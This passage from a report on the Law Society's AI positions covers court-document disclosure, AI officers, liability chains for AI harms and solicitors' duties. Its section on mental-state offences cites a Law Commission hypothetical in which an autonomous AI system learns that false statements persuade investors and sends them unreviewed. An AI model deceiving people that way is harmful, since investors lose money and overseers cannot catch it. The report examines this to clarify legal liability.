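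The Society's emphasis on definitions would help the man most at the review stage, where his rights depend on whether the officer's involvement was meaningful. It would do little about the cost of going to court, and BILETA's proposals are stronger on that point.

### Court documents

In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, consulted on the use of AI in court documents, and the Society had to consider how much disclosure its own members should accept. The Council initially proposed that lawyers should declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. For most other documents, a named lawyer would only need to take professional responsibility.

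The Society supported "new, straightforward and pragmatic obligations" to disclose AI use, or to declare that there had been none, in prescribed circumstances. Carey's *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents* reports that the Society preferred gradual change to amending the Civil Procedure Rules immediately. The Society asked for urgent guidance covering everyone involved in court proceedings, including people without lawyers. CMS's *Do we need more rules on use of AI in court proceedings?* (2026) reports that the Society also wanted the SRA to review its code of conduct. The Society again argued that disclosure was not enough by itself. In comments reported by Thorne (2026), it said solicitors also need training and support from their organisations to oversee AI properly.

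This was a lighter duty than the one the Society had proposed for public services in 2023, which would have covered every decision that AI made or informed. A reasonable case for the difference is that a solicitor answers to the court for a document and the other side can challenge it, while the hardship applicant may not know there is anything to challenge. This argument is weaker when the other side has no lawyer.

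The Council's final report in October 2026 contained 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case or skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's argument), and lawyers would not have to name the tools they used. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses would have to disclose when AI had generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would still have to draft the new rules.

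Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that the working group wanted witnesses to give evidence in their own words, and was concerned with AI's effect on a document rather than the use of a particular tool. A witness therefore need not declare a harmless spelling correction. But a chatbot that changes "I think he was angry" to "he was angry" has changed the evidence, and the witness may sign the statement without noticing.

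The Society has told firms that they may sometimes need a client's consent to use AI (Rose, 2026, *Law Society: You may sometimes need client consent to use AI*). Firms that charge by time should not bill for the hours a task would have taken without AI.

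## Assigning responsibility and liability when AI causes harm

The Law Society wanted a named person inside certain organisations to oversee their use of AI. It also wanted clearer rules on who is liable when that oversight fails.

### The AI officer

According to Whittaker, the Society proposed an AI officer for legal entities above a certain size, those operating in high-risk areas, and those developing AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The officer would need to understand the relevant law and ethics, the technology, technical standards, security controls and data protection, and to engage with the board. Few people know all of this well. A large bank could build a team around the officer, but a medium-sized charity would probably add the title to someone's existing job.

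The closest model is the data protection officer, whom some organisations must appoint under data protection law. That officer advises and monitors, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise them for doing so. The Society wanted the person overseeing AI to also have the authority to question or override a system. This would make the officer more useful in an emergency but less independent. Someone who decides whether a lending system stays on is helping to run the business, and will find it harder to judge later whether the business ran the system well.

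The Society said that strategic and ethical decisions would still need collective responsibility, with the officer giving expert advice. For example, if a hospital's AI officer found that a system for prioritising patients underestimated how ill older people were, the officer could suspend it immediately. But the board would decide whether the hospital should ever accept a higher risk of error in return for shorter waiting times. If the officer carried all the responsibility, directors could take that risk and blame the officer when it went wrong.

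The published accounts don't specify a size threshold for appointing an AI officer or a penalty for failing to appoint one. They also don't explain whether officers would be personally liable or protected from dismissal. Size is a poor guide to risk, since a company of six people can sell recruitment software to hundreds of employers. If any regulated activity counted as high risk, a solicitor practising alone might have to appoint an AI officer. Parliament has not created the post, though Lord Holmes's bill included a similar one.

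### Due diligence and insurance

An officer needs records of AI systems to oversee them. The Society's proposed due diligence system would supply those records, which could also serve as evidence in court. If a company logged three near misses in March and kept using the system, a claimant could use the log to show that the company knew of the danger. But companies might respond by recording less, or by asking their lawyers to carry out the review in the hope that legal privilege would keep it out of court.

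The Society also wanted a better insurance market for AI, though neither its web summary nor Whittaker's account explains how the government should achieve this. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, said in *AI and the Law* (2025) that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to obtain, which may stop a useful project from starting. If the project goes ahead without cover and causes harm, the victims may get nothing or need help at public expense.

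An insurer has to estimate how often an AI system will fail and how much of the resulting loss its customer will have to pay. Good records would help it estimate the failure rate, but it would need liability rules to work out the customer's share.

### Who pays for a missed deadline

The Society described an "urgent need for explicit regulations delineating liability across the AI lifecycle". It also wanted guidelines on when an organisation may be liable for what an AI system does. The lifecycle can involve many companies. The Law Commission explains that one may collect the training data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth build the surrounding software, before a business uses the finished system.

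In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a 130-page legal statement on liability for AI harms, which is the fullest account of how present law would deal with such a chain. The taskforce is a group of judges, lawyers and academics led by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. The following case is invented to illustrate how the law might apply.

A manufacturer hires a law firm to sue a supplier over faulty parts. It has six years from the breach of contract to start the claim. The firm uses a lawtech tool that reads case files and enters deadlines in a calendar. The vendor built the tool on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. The tool takes the date of a later delivery by mistake, so the calendar shows the deadline four months late. The firm misses the real deadline and the manufacturer loses a claim that would have brought it £200,000.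 (If the claim might have failed anyway, a court would reduce the damages to reflect that.)

The manufacturer's claim against its law firm is the strongest. The firm owed the manufacturer a duty of reasonable care and skill, both under their contract and in negligence, and using software does not remove that duty. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports the Taskforce's view that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. If nobody compared the calendar with the delivery note, the manufacturer should recover its £200,000, normally from the firm's professional indemnity insurer.

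The result is less certain if the firm was careful. Suppose it had tested the tool on 500 old files without finding an error, and a solicitor checked a sample of new deadlines every week. If competent firms generally did the same, a court might find no negligence. According to the Law Society Gazette, Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, acknowledged this possible gap, where reasonable use of AI still causes harm. But a court would probably be reluctant to excuse the firm, because checking a date takes minutes and missing it can destroy the claim.

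**The law firm's claim against the vendor** depends mainly on their contract. The Taskforce found that AI poses no special difficulty for contract law, but the contract may leave the firm with most of the loss. If the vendor had capped its liability at a year's fees of £15,000, the firm or its insurer would bear the other £185,000 unless the firm could show that the cap was unreasonable. A court might also reduce the firm's damages if the firm had ignored an instruction to check every date. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's example of a user who fails to follow instructions and warnings.

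**The client's claim against the vendor** is harder because the two have no contract. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports the Taskforce's view that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm. A wrong date is an obvious risk of a deadline tool. But the client lost only money, and English courts usually allow negligence claims for purely financial loss only when the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. The vendor dealt with the law firm and may never have heard of the client.

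**A claim against the model developer** faces the same obstacle and others. The Taskforce thought that developers of general-purpose models would rarely be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. It also thought a developer or deployer was highly likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts "of the kind in question" were unforeseeable. Liability could therefore depend heavily on how broadly a judge defined the kind of act. A developer could foresee that a language model might misread a date, but may not have foreseen that a law firm would rely on the result without checking it.

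Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the firm could ask the vendor or developer to contribute to the damages it pays, a route that A&O Shearman's *AI liability* discusses. But the Act applies only to someone who is also liable to the client for the same damage, so the firm would have to overcome the obstacles the client faced.

Proving what went wrong could also be difficult. The firm may have uploaded a blurred scan, the vendor's software may have dropped a page, or the model may have confused two dates. The Law Commission warned that companies may protect the relevant data as trade secrets and that claimants may need expensive experts. Expert fees could consume much of a £200,000 claim.

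The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for defective products without proving anyone was careless, but it would not help the manufacturer. The Taskforce thought pure software was unlikely to count as goods under the Act. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Act's strict liability covers death, injury and damage to private property, so a lost commercial claim would fall outside it anyway.

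In the ordinary case, the client gets compensation and the firm's insurer argues with the vendor. Someone who relied on a free legal chatbot instead of hiring a solicitor could miss the same deadline and have no firm or insurer to claim against. That may be part of what the Society meant when it said liability for lawtech had important implications for access to justice.

### Offences that depend on a mental state

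Most crimes require proof of a state of mind (*mens rea*), such as knowledge, intention or recklessness, which an AI system does not have. According to the Law Gazette, the Society wanted the Law Commission or the government to review crimes and civil offences that depend on a mental state, and to consider whether they should apply to harmful acts by AI and what would have to change.

The Law Commission's 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical company that uses an autonomous AI system to write to investors. The system learns that false statements are more persuasive and starts sending them, and no employee reads the messages first. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly make false statements to persuade someone to enter into certain agreements.

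Prosecutors would struggle to prove that the company knew about the statements, since nobody there had seen them. To prove recklessness, they would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and acted unreasonably in taking it. They could fail to show this if testing had suggested that false statements were very unlikely. Investors would then have lost money because of false statements for which nobody was criminally responsible.

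Prosecuting the AI system would require Parliament to give it legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property and face prosecution. The Law Commission considered this as a radical option for the future. It could fill some gaps, but Wiggin's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI and the law* notes the Commission's concern that AI systems could become "liability shields" for their developers. A system would also need its own money to pay a fine. It would be simpler to make it an offence to deploy such a system without reasonable checks, so that prosecutors could focus on what the company did beforehand. But this could criminalise people who were careless rather than dishonest.

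The Law Commission did not conduct the review the Society wanted. Its paper was general and proposed no reforms. The Taskforce did not address the issue either, because it limited its statement to private law and unintentional harm.

### Whether the Taskforce's statement weakens the case for legislation

The Taskforce published a draft in January 2026. In March, the Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said it needed to be "easier to legally prove what caused AI harm", according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026). The final statement appeared on 7 July with much the same conclusions as the draft.

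Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) identifies several additions, one of which partly responds to Jeffery's concern. Normally a claimant must prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach of duty. The Taskforce added that where several parties' breaches combine to cause one harm, it may be enough that the defendant's breach materially contributed to it. This could help if a vendor and a developer had both been careless, but the claimant would still have to prove that each owed a duty and breached it.

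The Taskforce also added an analysis of duties that a person cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. A hospital with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes harm that the hospital had to prevent, even if allowing the AI's use was not negligent. This would close the gap for many patients, but it is less clear that it would help clients of a careful law firm.

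The Taskforce concluded that existing law can resolve most disputes about AI harm without a new liability regime. Its statement does not bind the courts, but judges have adopted its earlier statements on other technologies and have few decided cases on AI to consult. Brett Dixon, then the Society's vice president, welcomed the statement as giving solicitors "much needed clarity".

The Society had asked for guidelines on when an organisation may be liable, and the Taskforce has now provided something close to that for private disputes. This weakens the case for a general statute on AI liability. A broad new one might also disrupt rules that already work tolerably well, such as a client's right to sue a negligent solicitor.

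But a legal system can resolve every claim and still leave some victims without compensation. Lavy said the drafters had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be, so their confidence in existing law does not settle whether its results are fair. The Taskforce also exists partly to promote English law to technology businesses, so it has a reason to emphasise the law's strengths. The Law Commission, however, pointed out that people already cause some harms for which nobody is liable, and that a similar gap involving AI does not necessarily require reform.

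The statement does not cover data protection claims or public authorities' use of AI, so it offers little to someone who loses a benefit or a hardship grant because of a faulty system. Lavy also accepted that certainty about proving causation might have to wait for court decisions, in cases that someone will have to fund.

The argument for legislation is strongest on defective software, where the Taskforce itself identified a gap. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) had already described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose". The Commission's consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them. Where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, a court could presume that a product was defective unless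 the defendant proved otherwise.

These changes could help someone injured by a faulty medical app. They would probably not help the manufacturer with the missed deadline, because the Commission's main proposals extend compensation for psychiatric harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them for the law to change.

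### Confidentiality and privilege

Solicitors have professional duties whatever happens to the general law. The duty of confidentiality, which overlaps with privilege, stops a solicitor from revealing a client's information. Carelessly uploading a document can threaten both, since a document that is no longer confidential may lose its privilege.

In 2023 the Society asked the government to protect confidentiality and privilege. The Taskforce has since said that a solicitor who puts confidential or privileged information into an AI system that is not suitably secure is highly likely to breach their duty to the client.

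The Society gave more practical advice in a practice note on 21 October 2026, which Rose describes. A firm that uses AI within its own secure systems, and does not use the data to train a model, is unlikely to need the client's informed consent just for using AI, but it should probably still be open about doing so. It is likely to need specific consent to use client information in ways that could breach confidentiality, including to train AI.

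A firm could therefore explain in its standard client letter that it uses a secure tool to summarise documents. It would need a client's specific consent before letting a vendor train a model on her divorce papers. Even then, she might not be able to consent for her husband, whose bank statements may be in the same file.

### Accountability for AI-assisted work

The practice note's central point is that solicitors remain accountable for work that AI produces. The Society advises them to match human involvement to the risk and suggests treating AI output as sceptically as a trainee's work. On 17 August, the SRA had issued its own warning notice on the misuse of AI, according to JMW's *SRA AI warning notice*.

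Solicitors may also face claims for not using AI. The Taskforce gave the example of a solicitor in a large commercial case who does not advise the client to consider using an AI-assisted tool to review a huge number of documents. In its practice note, the Society replied that neither it nor the SRA had told solicitors when they should use AI, and that no such guidance was planned. That reply may affect future cases, because courts look at guidance from professional bodies when deciding what a competent solicitor would have done. But as more firms adopt these tools, expert witnesses may tell a court that competent solicitors use them, even without guidance from the Society.

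The comparison with a trainee fits AI agents less well, because they can carry out a series of steps with little human input. A trainee drafts a letter and waits for a solicitor to approve it, whereas an agent might send the letter, receive an offer and accept it before anyone checks its work. The Society said in the practice note that human oversight becomes increasingly important with such systems.

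In a report earlier that month, it had examined how AI agents might affect the courts. According to Hilborne (2026), in *Agentic AI could become "default doorway" into justice system*, researchers reviewed developments in China, the US, Estonia and the UK, and interviewed 19 people at the forefront of AI in the legal sector and 11 experts in the justice system. They found that the justice system was not yet using agents, so the report offers informed predictions rather than evidence of how agents perform there.

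The researchers expected that agents might draft claims, negotiate and choose the next step in a dispute. They thought it could become hard to tell "where human accountability begins and ends" when a result comes from a chain of human and machine actions. The practice note makes it fairly clear that solicitors remain accountable for their own agents. It gives no answer for a case where a tenant's agent settles a dispute with a landlord's agent and neither the tenant nor the landlord has a lawyer or has read the terms.
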